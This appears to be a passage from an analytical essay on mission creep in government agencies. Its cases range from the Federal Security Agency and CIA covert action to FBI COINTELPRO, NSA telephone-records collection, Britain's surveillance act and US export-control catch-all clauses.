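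The new agency soon had duties that no modern government would combine. It paid social security benefits, screened new drugs and printed books for the blind. During the war it trained workers for war industries, helped relocate Japanese Americans, fought prostitution near army camps and passed White House money to secret research on biological weapons. In 1953 it became the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which by the 1970s accounted for nearly half of federal spending outside defence.

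Cuéllar explains this growth by three processes, in all of which the White House is the main actor:

- **Capacity-building.** The new agency gave the president a layer of loyal appointees above bureaus that had been hard to control. His opponents had gained eighty seats in the 1938 elections, so he had reason to fear that Congress would starve or hobble his programmes. From inside a larger organisation, the bureaus could also share money and staff.
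- **Coalition expansion.** Mixing welfare with defence made welfare harder to cut. A conservative legislator who disliked federal health programmes had to worry that cutting them would really weaken the war effort, or that voters would think it had. The agency's food inspectors, for their part, insisted that their work was essential to the army's performance.
- **Endogenous crisis.** An endogenous crisis is one whose apparent size depends on what politicians do about it. Voters can't easily judge how bad a situation is, so they draw conclusions from official behaviour, and a president who spends political capital on a huge new agency makes the danger look greater.

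The ambiguity of the word "security" did much to widen mandates. In the 1930s the word suggested pensions and unemployment insurance at least as readily as armies. Roosevelt's administration deliberately blurred the two meanings, so a mandate to provide security could cover almost anything the president cared about.

Most of this expansion was authorised. Congress had granted the power to reorganise and could have rejected the plan, and *The New York Times* put the story on its front page. The weapons research is different because voters did not know about it and so could not object. Cuéllar describes the agency's broad mandate as cover for sensitive projects of this kind. An outsider who came across one more research grant in such a varied agency would have had little reason to ask about it.

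The Federal Security Agency never had a narrow mandate, so its history is better evidence about politicians' motives than about what happens to narrow mandates. The approaching war also created a need to train workers and keep soldiers healthy. The same history includes an example of the kind of caution Wilson described. The Social Security Board, a bureau within the agency, sometimes turned down opportunities to expand, and some early supporters of social security wanted to concentrate on ordinary wage earners while the new system was at its most fragile. Farm workers were brought in only around 1950.

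People who want an agency to do less of its current work may also give it new duties. Cuéllar mentions the National Rifle Association's interest in the duties of federal firearms agents, and suggests the association understood that a bureau with more duties and the same budget has less time to regulate guns. Even well-meant additions can crowd out an agency's existing work, including the task it was founded to do. When the Coast Guard became part of the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, it cut back its environmental activities to make room for security.

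### Crises and the language of security

Emergencies widen mandates faster. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew in the twentieth century by a ratchet effect. In a war or depression it takes on new powers, and afterwards it gives up some of them but keeps more than it would have had without the crisis. Agencies, taxes and legal precedents remain, and the public has grown used to the new arrangements.

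Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917, for example, to control commerce with Germany and its allies. In March 1933, in peacetime, Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country during a financial panic, and Congress approved within days. This extended a law about wartime enemies to American banks, but few people objected, because the panic was real and the closure helped to end it.

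Higgs's theory concerns the size and reach of government as a whole and does not predict which agency will gain. Many wartime controls did end, including most Second World War price controls. Some crisis measures remain because legislators debated them and decided to keep them. The ratchet is therefore evidence of mission creep only where a power outlived its emergency without anyone deciding to keep it.

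An agency can gain powers from a crisis even if it did not fail. In the early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market. Cuéllar describes how Senator Estes Kefauver used public alarm over the episode to create an atmosphere of crisis, which helped him get the FDA wider powers. Cuéllar also notes that FDA staff had already been looking at whether drugs were effective before any statute required it. Officials had therefore stretched the mandate a little before Kefauver, who had his own agenda, openly enlarged it.

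Politicians can give an ordinary problem the urgency of a crisis by describing it as a matter of security. The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler calls one version of this "cybersecuritization" in an article announced as forthcoming in the *University of Illinois Law Review* (Berkman Klein Center, *Cybersecurity Mission Creep*, 2026). The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (2026), lists issues that policymakers have recast as cybersecurity, including misinformation, children's use of social media, antitrust, sex trafficking and alleged misconduct by journalists.

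Fidler grants that these problems are important but objects to what happens once people label them security problems. Security seems to override competing considerations, so a question with several sides, such as how much freedom teenagers should have online, becomes a question about stopping a threat. Policymakers then defer to security specialists, who may know a lot about computer networks but have no special expertise on teenagers. The public finds it harder to see who made the choice and why.

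The argument is about issues more than agencies, and a relabelled issue doesn't have to go to a security agency. But the label makes that more likely, and it weakens the test of whether the founding justification covers the new work. Judging newspaper articles is outside the mandate of an agency created to protect computer networks. Once people describe a false article as an attack on the nation's information systems, the agency can say that it is doing what it always did. Some relabelling is justified, though. Hospitals became a cybersecurity problem when criminals began locking their computers for ransom, and officials who ignored this for fear of mission creep would have served patients badly.

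### Blame for missed dangers

An agency that decides which cases to control can err by controlling something harmless or by leaving something dangerous alone. People tend to punish the second mistake more, a tendency called blame asymmetry. People can see and name the victims of a missed danger, but those harmed by a needless control, such as patients who never received a safe drug because its approval took too long, often don't know they lost anything.

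A little algebra shows how much difference this makes. Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, Lf the loss from a needless control (a false alarm) and Lm the loss from a miss. Leaving the case alone has an expected loss of p × Lm. Controlling it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × Lf. Control is the better choice when

p × Lm > (1 − p) × Lf, or equivalently p > Lf / (Lf + Lm).

If a miss harms society 9 times as much as a needless control does, the agency should control any case with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. But if the hearings and resignations that would follow a miss make it 99 times as bad for the agency as a needless control, the agency will control any case with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

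The agency's interest and the public's diverge in cases between 1% and 10%. If the agency controls a hundred cases with a 3% chance each, it needlessly restricts about 97, a loss to society of 97 units, and prevents about three misses, which would have been a loss of 27. Society would do better to leave all hundred alone. But from the agency's point of view, the three misses would be a loss of 297, so controlling everything looks prudent even to officials who are neither ambitious nor dishonest.

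The formula assumes that controls work and that they do no harm when the case really is dangerous, and it ignores the staff time they take up. The threshold also depends heavily on the estimate of Lm. For a danger that could kill millions, a very low threshold may be right for society too, and then an agency that controls nearly everything is doing its job. This is also why recasting a problem as a security threat is so effective. Someone who persuades the public that a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, when people used to think it was 9 times as bad, lowers the threshold from 10% to 1% without offering any new evidence that the danger is likely.

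Drug regulation offers some evidence of this asymmetry. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a new drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. The imbalance can be overcome, however. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because they were dying while drugs awaited approval, and within a few years the agency had created faster routes for medicines against life-threatening diseases. These patients knew that the delay was harming them and, unlike most victims of needless controls, they were organised.

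Over-control within a mandate is not mission creep. Whether blame asymmetry also pushes an agency beyond its mandate depends on what people blame it for. An agency blamed for any disaster it might conceivably have prevented has a reason to take on cases just outside its field. But if people blame it only for failures at its assigned tasks, the sensible course is to refuse new ones, because each is another way to fail. Hoover saw drug enforcement this way.

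Clear boundaries help officials avoid blame, because they can point to the law and say that a case belonged to another agency. That defence worked for the FBI as long as another agency handled drugs. It works less well when no other agency has the relevant skills.

### What would count against each theory

These explanations overlap, and any real expansion may involve several. But they lead to different expectations about an agency with a narrow mandate, and each would be hard to defend if certain things happened regularly.

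| Explanation | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Niskanen: budgets | Constant requests for more money; new work only once demand for the old service is exhausted | Agencies that often refuse tasks that come with money |
| Downs: territory | Expansion into neighbouring fields that affect the agency's existing work | Frequent jumps into unrelated fields |
| Dunleavy: interesting work | Senior officials take on prestigious tasks and give away routine ones | Senior officials who fight to keep large, dull operations |
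| Wilson: autonomy | Refusal of tasks that risk scandal, rivals or divided support | Agencies that volunteer for such tasks without pressure from above |
| Cuéllar: political strategy | New tasks that follow the needs of presidents and legislators, often through a link to a popular function | Expansion that agencies begin and politicians resist |
| Higgs: ratchet | Expansion in emergencies, part of which survives them | Powers that lapse fully afterwards, or steady widening in quiet years |
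| Blame asymmetry | Tighter control after a publicised miss, and expansion where people would blame the agency for a danger outside its mandate | Agencies that relax after a publicised false alarm as readily as they tighten after a miss |

The most useful evidence of why a mandate widened is usually who first proposed the new task, whether the agency lobbied for it, and whether money came with it. This is easy to misread, because an agency that wants a new power can ask a friendly legislator to propose it, and a minister who wants to avoid responsibility can encourage the agency to ask for it. Timing is harder to fake. If a power appears in draft bills for years and passes in the week after a disaster, the disaster explains the timing, but somebody wanted the power before the disaster happened.

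## Intelligence agencies: open-ended duties and reused surveillance powers

Outsiders can rarely find out who first proposed that an agency take on a new task. American intelligence agencies are an exception because a Senate committee led by Frank Church of Idaho examined their files in 1975 and 1976, after newspapers reported illegal spying. The Church Committee published many of the secret directives and memoranda behind the agencies' new work. President Gerald Ford had also asked a commission led by his vice-president, Nelson Rockefeller, to determine whether the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had exceeded its legal authority inside the United States.

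The history of these agencies shows in unusual detail how narrow mandates widen, but not how often. The agencies work in secret, and investigators looked into them because something had gone wrong, so they are not a fair sample.

### The CIA's fifth duty

Congress created the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947. After Pearl Harbor, the agency's supporters wanted one office to put together what the army, the navy and the State Department each knew. Many legislators feared it would become a secret police force. Representative Clarence Brown of Ohio said he did not want any president to have a gestapo of his own. The Act therefore gave the agency "no police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". It also listed the agency's duties, mostly advising on, coordinating, evaluating and distributing intelligence. According to the Rockefeller Commission's *The Sources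 of CIA Authority* (1975), the House added this detail so that a president could not change the agency's basic functions without going back to Congress.

The fifth duty on the list undid much of that work by letting the National Security Council give the CIA "such other functions and duties related to intelligence affecting the national security" as it saw fit. The council consists of the president and his senior foreign-policy and defence officials. A clause that lets someone give an agency duties the law does not list is called a residual clause. This one came almost word for word from the directive that set up the CIA's predecessor in 1946.

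The United States had little experience of peacetime intelligence, and several witnesses told Congress that the council would need the flexibility the clause gave it. Others wanted to delete the clause to stop the CIA from collecting intelligence itself. Congress kept it, expecting the council to use it for espionage abroad. But the Rockefeller Commission found that nobody in the hearings or the floor debates had discussed the limits of the council's power to add duties.

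The council soon used the clause for covert action, which means secretly influencing events in other countries rather than gathering information about them. In September 1947, two months after the Act became law, the CIA's general counsel advised that Congress had not intended the agency to do such work and would have to authorise and fund it first. In December the council nevertheless ordered the CIA, in directive NSC 4-A, to run covert psychological operations against Soviet influence, citing the fifth duty as its authority.

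In *Coordination of Foreign Information Measures*, the council's executive secretary, Sidney Souers (1947), circulated a draft that called the CIA "the logical agency" for secret propaganda because spying used similar methods. The CIA also had experienced staff, about a third of whom had served in the wartime Office of Strategic Services, which had run sabotage and propaganda as well as spies. The State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* gives the CIA's control of unvouchered funds as part of the reason for the choice. The agency could spend this money without public accounts, and having it meant that nobody needed to ask Congress for more.

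Six months later a second directive, NSC 10/2, added economic warfare, sabotage and help for guerrillas. The agency had gained new powers, and its purpose had widened from informing the government to also acting for it.

### Who wanted covert action

The Church Committee traced the idea of covert action to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, rather than to the CIA. In late 1946 Patterson suggested that officials study psychological warfare. A year later the heads of the armed services proposed that the State Department run it, and President Harry Truman agreed. George Marshall, the secretary of state, had just announced his plan for rebuilding Europe and feared that exposure of secret operations would discredit it. He objected so strongly that Truman reversed the decision within three weeks. The departments wanted to control covert action without taking the blame for it, and the CIA was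 a convenient place to put it.

The agency's leaders disagreed with one another and changed their minds. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, its director, had urged the government to consider psychological operations, but in October 1947 he thought they belonged to the military and needed authorisation from Congress. In December his deputy insisted that the CIA "must be the sole agency to conduct organized foreign clandestine operations". By May 1948, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records, Hillenkoetter was arguing that peacetime covert operations should go to the CIA. A few weeks later, tired of the State Department's demands for control, he wrote: "Let State run it and let it have no connection at all with us." The State Department's history of the dispute documents all of this. His behaviour fits Wilson's view of agency heads quite well, since he seems to have wanted either sole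 control of covert operations or no involvement in them.

The growth that followed surprised even the people who had asked for it. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, had proposed a director of covert operations with a staff of eight. The resulting Office of Policy Coordination sat inside the CIA but took its guidance from the State and Defense departments. The U.S. Senate committee published its figures:

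| | 1949 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 302 | 2,812, plus 3,142 overseas contract personnel |
| Budget | $4.7 million | $82 million |
| Overseas stations | 7 | 47 |

Much of this was due to the Korean War. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs asked for paramilitary operations in Korea and China. The office's staff rose from 584 in fiscal year 1950 to 1,531 in fiscal year 1951, mostly to carry out these operations.

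The office's organisation also encouraged growth. To keep trained people and foreign stations ready, it had to budget in advance, and it based its budget on the number of projects it expected to run. Officers judged one another by the number and importance of the projects they started, so they competed to start more. By 1952 the office had about forty projects under way in one central European country.

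The office's supervisors could have slowed this growth but had no procedure for doing so. Representatives of the State and Defense departments met the head of the office, Frank Wisner, about once a week, but they did not approve individual projects. The drafters of the directive had assumed that covert action would be exceptional and saw no need for strict approval. The council had made no attempt to limit the growth before a new CIA director, Walter Bedell Smith, asked it for clearer instructions in 1951.

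Kennan told the U.S. Senate committee in 1975 that the office "did not work out at all the way I had conceived it". He had imagined a facility that would be used occasionally and might do nothing for years at a time. His surprise deserves some scepticism, because in 1948 he had pressed his superiors to act before they lost the chance of getting secret funds from Congress. Until 1950 he was also one of the two officials supposed to guide the office.

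A smaller episode from the same years is better evidence of an agency that expanded on its own. In 1951 the CIA's deputy director, William Jackson, agreed to leave political research to the State Department and planned to shut down the CIA's own. The researchers stayed and began compiling a daily bulletin. Then the CIA's clandestine branches asked them for research, fearing that relying on the State Department would endanger secret operations. Soon the group was also doing political research for other departments. The expansion was fairly harmless, which may be why few people have heard of it, but no president or cabinet member had asked for it, and it went against Jackson's explicit decision.

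### Approval by silence

The CIA's legal authority for covert action remained in dispute for decades. The U.S. Senate committee accepted that some operations were "related to intelligence" because they used the same agents and methods and sometimes produced information. It did not accept that this was true of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In a letter to Church, the CIA argued that a specific charter for covert action would be difficult to find in the 1947 Act, but that the president's own powers and the money Congress had provided were enough. *Letter to Honorable John McClellan from Stansfield Turner*, which a later CIA director sent to a senior senator, comes with a 1975 memorandum that also relies on the Act itself and on ratification by Congress.

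The argument that Congress approved covert action by funding the CIA is weaker than it sounds. Congress as a whole had never voted on the CIA's budget, which was hidden in other agencies' appropriations. Only a few members of a few committees had heard about the operations, and the rest could hardly ratify what they didn't know about. In December 1974 Congress passed the Hughes–Ryan Amendment, which required the president to approve each operation as important to national security and to report it to the appropriate committees. The Senate committee reasoned that from then on Congress had the information and the power to stop covert action, so if it did nothing, there would be a convincing case that it had consented.

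Covert action continued. *A Look Back … The Church Committee Meets*, the CIA's short account of the inquiry, notes that Church and his colleagues themselves concluded that the country needed a capability for covert action, with proper safeguards. Covert action began as mission creep and became an authorised expansion after 27 years, much as the Secret Service's protection of presidents had.

### Operation CHAOS

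The CIA got around the explicit ban on internal security functions, which ought to have been harder to evade than a list of duties. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson suspected that foreign communists were behind the protests against the Vietnam War, and he pressed the CIA to find the connection. Its director, Richard Helms, set up a unit to look for it that August. The unit's work, later named Operation CHAOS, continued under Richard Nixon and produced files on about 7,200 Americans and a computer index of roughly 300,000 people and organisations.

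The legal reasoning was that the CIA may study foreign influence, and that finding out whether foreigners influence an American student group requires studying the group. The same reasoning made the work hard to end. The CIA repeatedly reported finding no significant foreign direction, but the White House was sure the link existed and took these reports as a reason to search harder. The U.S. Senate committee noted that such programmes continued under presidential orders even when they found no significant foreign connections.

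In February 1969 Helms sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a paper on student unrest and warned him that its section on American students dealt with "an area not within the charter of this Agency". Nobody outside the agency was checking whether its domestic activities stayed within that charter. A subcommittee of the National Security Council reviewed risky operations abroad, but the Rockefeller Commission found no case in which the CIA had submitted a domestic activity to the subcommittee.

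In this case, pressure from two presidents widened the mandate to cover Americans at home as well as foreigners. The CIA closed the operation in March 1974, nine months before the reporter Seymour Hersh described it in *The New York Times*. Rockefeller's commission concluded that parts of the operation had unlawfully exceeded the agency's authority, and in 1976 Ford restricted the CIA's domestic work by executive order. The 1947 ban had not prevented CHAOS, but it gave investigators a text to judge the operation by, which made CHAOS much harder to defend than covert action abroad.

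### The FBI and political opinions

The Federal Bureau of Investigation had a narrower mandate in 1924 than a decade later. In the Palmer raids of 1919 and 1920, the Justice Department had rounded up thousands of suspected radicals, many without warrants. Harlan Fiske Stone, who became attorney general in 1924, announced that the Bureau was "not concerned with political or other opinions of individuals" and would investigate only conduct that federal law forbade. He put J. Edgar Hoover in charge of carrying out this policy.

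Stone's limit was his policy as attorney general, and Congress never made it law. On 24 August 1936, President Franklin Roosevelt privately asked Hoover for a broad picture of communist and fascist movements in the United States. Hoover pointed to an old appropriations law that let the Bureau investigate matters for the State Department, so the secretary of state made the request the next day. The law worked as a residual clause, although its drafters probably did not think of it as one.

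Roosevelt left no known written order, and the record of what he wanted comes from Hoover's own memoranda. The claim that the president ordered the intelligence gathering therefore depends on the word of the official who gained power from it. Hoover told his field offices to collect information on subversive activities from all possible sources, which was probably more than Roosevelt had asked for.

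In a 1938 plan for expanding the Bureau's intelligence work, Hoover advised proceeding "with the utmost degree of secrecy in order to avoid criticism or objections". He did not want to ask for new legislation because that would attract attention. Roosevelt approved the plan. In 1941 the Bureau began investigating whether the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People had communist connections, and it continued for about twenty-five years, although an early report had said that the association tended to avoid such connections.

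In 1956 the Bureau began to sabotage people as well as watch them, through a programme called COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"). It started with the Communist Party and spread to white supremacists, black activists and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and spread false rumours that members were informers. The Church Committee counted more than 2,000 such actions. In 1964, in a related campaign, the Bureau posted Martin Luther King a tape of recordings from hidden microphones, along with a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

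Roosevelt began the first of these expansions, which widened the Bureau's purpose from investigating crimes to monitoring opinions. The second, COINTELPRO, added new powers and was the Bureau's own idea. In 1958 Hoover told the Eisenhower cabinet something about the operations against communists, but the Bureau did not intend outsiders to know that the programme existed. According to the committee, the Bureau acted partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that made it harder to prosecute dissidents openly.

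Activists exposed the FBI's COINTELPRO programme in March 1971, when they broke into a small Bureau office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. Hoover closed the programme the next month. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that tied domestic security investigations to evidence of violence and lawbreaking. Congress debated a statutory charter for the Bureau but never passed one, so later attorneys general were free to relax Levi's rules, and did so in 1983, 2002 and 2008.

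### Telegrams and watch lists

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had no public mandate. Truman created it by a secret memorandum in 1952. It inherited Project SHAMROCK from the army, which had read international telegrams under wartime censorship. In August 1945 the army asked the three main American telegraph companies to keep supplying copies. The companies worried about the law, and in 1947 the secretary of defence, James Forrestal, assured them that the government would protect them. In the project's last years, NSA analysts selected about 150,000 telegrams a month to read. The Church Committee thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans.

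The original targets were the coded messages of foreign governments. In the early 1960s the companies began storing traffic on magnetic tape, which allowed a computer to search it for any name. This required no new agreement with the companies.

Other agencies soon supplied names for the watch lists. The Secret Service sent names of people who might threaten the president, drug enforcement officials sent names of suspected traffickers, and from 1967 the army and the FBI sent names of people involved in protests. The NSA gave the lists a formal charter in 1969 under the name MINARET and sent out its reports with nothing to show where they came from. Its director testified that the lists held about 1,650 American names between 1967 and 1973, 450 of them related to drugs. An internal history declassified in 2013 shows that Frank Church was on the lists.

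This was function creep in the sense discussed earlier, because the government widened its use of material it already had. The NSA was fulfilling requests from its customers. It stopped circulating the reports in 1973, after a Supreme Court ruling on domestic wiretaps led the attorney general to object. SHAMROCK ended in May 1975, after the committee had begun asking questions. Congress then passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required the government to get a special court's approval for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the country.

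### What "relevant" came to mean

The 1978 Act was the strongest reform to come out of the scandals, but one part of it later led to a new case of mission creep. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Section 215 of that law widened the government's power to obtain business records through the special court. In March 2006 Congress tried to tighten the section by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation.

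By then the NSA had been collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk since 2001 on the president's authority alone. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In May 2006 the government asked the court to approve the collection under Section 215. It argued that the records included terrorists' calls, that analysts could find them only by searching the whole set, and that the whole set was therefore relevant. The court heard only the government's side, agreed, and kept its interpretation secret.

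The court's rules limited searches more than collection. An analyst had to start from a number with a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist link but could then follow its contacts for three steps. If every telephone had 75 contacts and none of them overlapped, one search would take in

75 + 75² + 75³ = 75 + 5,625 + 421,875 = 427,575 numbers.

Contacts overlap, so the real figure would be lower, and analysts started from fewer than 300 numbers in 2012. Even so, they could reach a large part of the population from a few hundred suspect numbers.

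Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave one of the court's orders to *The Guardian*, which published it in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported on the programme in January 2014. It reviewed the cases officials had cited as successes and found none in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect in one case in seven years. He had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

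The board's majority also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Two of the five members disagreed and thought the government's legal reading was reasonable. Their view had some support, since about fifteen judges of the special court had approved the orders. Officials also argued that the records were useful for ruling out a domestic link after an attack abroad, a benefit that a count of foiled plots would miss. The majority did not think this benefit justified keeping a record of nearly everyone's calls.

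In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the programme went beyond what the statute authorised. The court called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government argued that Congress had ratified the programme by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, but the judges replied that Congress could not have ratified an interpretation that the public and many of its own members knew nothing about. The Senate committee had made nearly the same argument about covert action forty years earlier.

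The USA Freedom Act, which became law in June 2015, left the records with the telephone companies and required the government to name a specific person, account or device when requesting them. By then the agency's coverage had widened from suspects' records to almost everybody's. The White House began the programme, government lawyers stretched the meaning of the word intended to limit it, and the judges responsible for checking them approved it.

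### A British law and a school place

This kind of widening can happen without secrecy. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 was a public statute, and Parliament approved the orders that extended it. The Act set rules for intercepting communications, obtaining telephone and internet records, following people covertly and using informers. Ministers presented it largely as a response to serious crime and new technology, but it let public bodies, including local councils, follow people to prevent or detect any crime, however minor. It also had its own residual clause, which let a minister add further purposes by an order that both Houses approved.

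In 2002 the Home Secretary, David Blunkett, proposed giving a long list of departments, councils and health bodies access to communications records. He withdrew the plan within days of a public outcry and admitted the government had got it wrong. A more limited version passed the following year. By 2008, according to press reports, nearly 800 bodies had powers under the Act, 474 of them councils.

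In early 2008 council officials from Poole, on the south coast of England, followed Jenny Paton, her partner and their three daughters for about three weeks. They suspected the family of lying about its address to get a child into a popular school, and recorded the movements of the family car. The family did live in the school's catchment area. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that the council had acted unlawfully.

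The number of bodies with access to records grew mainly by authorised expansion, since ministers proposed it and Parliament voted for it after a noisy argument. Poole's use of its powers is closer to creep. The council decided for itself that a school place justified covert surveillance, and probably no minister had used that example when the bill was before Parliament. In the Act's defence, some of what looked like a new power was the regulation of an old practice, because councils had followed suspected benefit cheats and rogue traders before 2000 with no statutory rules. Without the Act, Paton would also have found it much harder to win a ruling.

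From November 2012, the Protection of Freedoms Act required councils to get a magistrate's approval before using these powers. A separate order limited covert surveillance by councils mostly to offences that carry at least six months in prison. Most of the bodies remained on the list. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which replaced the rules on communications records, still gives the Food Standards Agency and the Gambling Commission access to those records.

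### Did the agencies grow by themselves?

The documents show that politicians sought or approved much of this expansion, which makes it hard to blame on "rogue" agencies. Cabinet officials pushed the CIA into covert action although its own lawyer had advised against it. Two presidents demanded CHAOS, Roosevelt authorised domestic intelligence, George W. Bush started the bulk collection of telephone records, and British ministers extended the surveillance act. Otis Pike's House committee, which investigated at the same time as the Church committee, concluded that the CIA had been "utterly responsive to the instructions of the President". On the whole, explanations that stress politicians and crises fit these cases better than Niskanen's theory of budget-maximising officials.

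This is a good defence of the officials but a poor one of the expansions. A president is elected, but he is not the legislature, and neither legislators nor voters can object to a secret order. Judged by who decided and how openly, CHAOS would have been mission creep even if the president had ordered every detail. The defence is strongest for covert action, because the Congress of 1948 was so worried about the Soviet Union that it might well have agreed if asked. But that Congress also feared a gestapo, so it is very unlikely that it would have agreed to files on student protesters.

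The defence also depends on a clearer line between orders from above and initiatives from below than there was. Superiors tended to make vague requests, as Roosevelt did in 1936 and the council did in 1948, and the agency then decided how much to do. The Church Committee found that senior officials had made abuses possible by giving agencies broad authority without guidelines, and at times by preferring not to know the details. It also found that agencies had hidden improper activities from the people they were supposed to inform. The committee wrote that the "tendency of intelligence activities to expand beyond their initial scope" ran through all its findings on domestic spying, and that there is strong pressure to use information once an agency has collected it.

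If political leaders often want the extra work, a rule that restrains only the agency leaves out the people most likely to break it. The ban on internal security functions bound the CIA, but the CIA took its orders from the White House, and for seven years nobody outside the executive branch had a chance to say that those orders were illegal. Stone's limits lasted until a president wanted something else. Levi's guidelines worked better for a while, but attorneys general had the power to rewrite them and used it.

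Nearly all the American corrections depended on a burglar, a reporter, a contractor or a Senate investigator breaking secrecy, and they came slowly. SHAMROCK ran for thirty years, COINTELPRO for fifteen and the bulk collection of telephone records for almost fourteen. In Poole, the law was public and the family could complain to a tribunal. The tribunal ruled about two and a half years after the surveillance, and the new restrictions followed two years later.

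## Export controls: from lists of items to catch-all clauses

Government lawyers had to stretch the word "relevant" before the NSA could collect telephone records in bulk under Section 215. Export control officials seldom need to stretch a word that far, because their regulations include clauses written to cover unlisted items. These clauses are public, and there are good reasons for them. The American ones were first aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used one to restrict two commercial AI models.

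Export controls restrict the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. Many cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers dual-use controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

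### How a catch-all clause works

A control list describes items by their technical specifications, and exporters need a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. The United States and its allies list fermenters that hold 20 litres or more, for example, because the same vessel can grow cells for a vaccine or bacteria for a weapon. With such a list, exporters can easily check whether an item is covered, and officials can't stop a shipment just because they dislike the buyer.

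But buyers can read the list too. A buyer for a weapons programme could order a dozen 19-litre fermenters, along with ordinary pumps, filters and steel tanks that aren't on any list. If the list were the only rule, the sale would be legal even if the buyer had told the seller what the equipment was for.

A catch-all clause closes this gap by extending control to unlisted items because of their suspected use or user. The American version works in four steps:

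1. Start with any item subject to the EAR, listed or not. That includes nearly everything made in the United States, down to office furniture.
2. Ask what the item is for and who will receive it. The rules name forbidden end uses, such as making nerve gas, and forbidden end users, such as the intelligence services of certain foreign armies.
3. Ask what the exporter knows. An exporter who knows that an item is going to a forbidden use or user needs a licence. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, and ignoring warning signs is no defence. One of BIS's examples of a warning sign is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers.
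4. If the exporter knows nothing, BIS can inform it that a licence is required, because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in the wrong hands. From then on the exporter needs a licence, whatever it believes about the buyer.

Lawyers call the notice in the last step an "is informed" letter. A typical clause, which BIS (2022) published for certain cameras and optical sensors, lets the bureau act "either individually by specific notice or through amendment to the EAR", so it can send a private letter to one company or issue a public rule for everyone.

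The letters have advantages. The government may have secret intelligence about a buyer that no seller could discover, and a public rule would warn the buyer and give others time to stockpile. But the letters also cut out the public. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a letter takes effect immediately, without the notice and comment period that normally precedes a regulation.

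Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters are fairly regular in the semiconductor trade with China and often precede public restrictions. Nvidia received one covering its A100 and H100 AI chips in August 2022, and a public rule followed in October. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), BIS sent Nvidia further letters about China as recently as 2025.

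### From nerve gas to supercomputers

President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Western firms had sold Iraq much of the industrial equipment it used to make chemical weapons and missiles. Under rules issued in 1991, exporters needed a licence for any item if they knew, or the government had told them, that it was meant for chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. The main export statute had lapsed in September 1990, so Bush relied largely on emergency powers. Congress wrote parts of the policy into law in the early 1990s and gave the whole export control system a permanent statutory basis in 2018.

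The weapons rules still stand near the beginning of Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the controls on uses and users. BIS and its predecessor have added a good deal since:

| Year | Addition to the controls on uses and users |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Named organisations that might divert items to weapons of mass destruction (the Entity List) |
| 2007 | Military uses in China, for certain items |
| 2008 | Organisations acting against US national security or foreign policy interests (new grounds for the Entity List) |
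| 2020 | Military users in China, and more items |
| 2021 | Military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, for any item |
| 2022 | Supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China |

The Entity List is in effect a permanent "is informed" letter to everyone. It began as a warning about weapons programmes, but the 2008 wording allowed listings on other grounds. BIS used the new grounds to list the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, and later that year the makers of cameras and face-recognition software that China used against its Uyghur minority. In 2020 it added firms that had helped to build artificial islands in the South China Sea, and in 2021 the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. None of these listings depended on a link to weapons of mass destruction, though many people will think the companies deserved them.

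The change was fairly open. BIS proposed it in 2007, took comments and published a final rule a year later. It was weaker on who made the decision, because an agency widened its own grounds for action, although Congress accepted the result in 2018 when ECRA authorised a list of foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy. The phrase "foreign policy interests" works much like a residual clause, because it covers almost anything an administration cares about.

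The number of Chinese entities on the list then grew from 218 in 2018 to 787 at the end of 2023 (BIS 2024). Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and export risks, put the worldwide total at more than 3,400 in September 2025.

BIS's budget also grew, though less sharply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, an increase of $97 million. GAO also found that, despite its growing workload, BIS had not assessed its long-term staffing needs, as a bureau trying to maximise its budget presumably would have.

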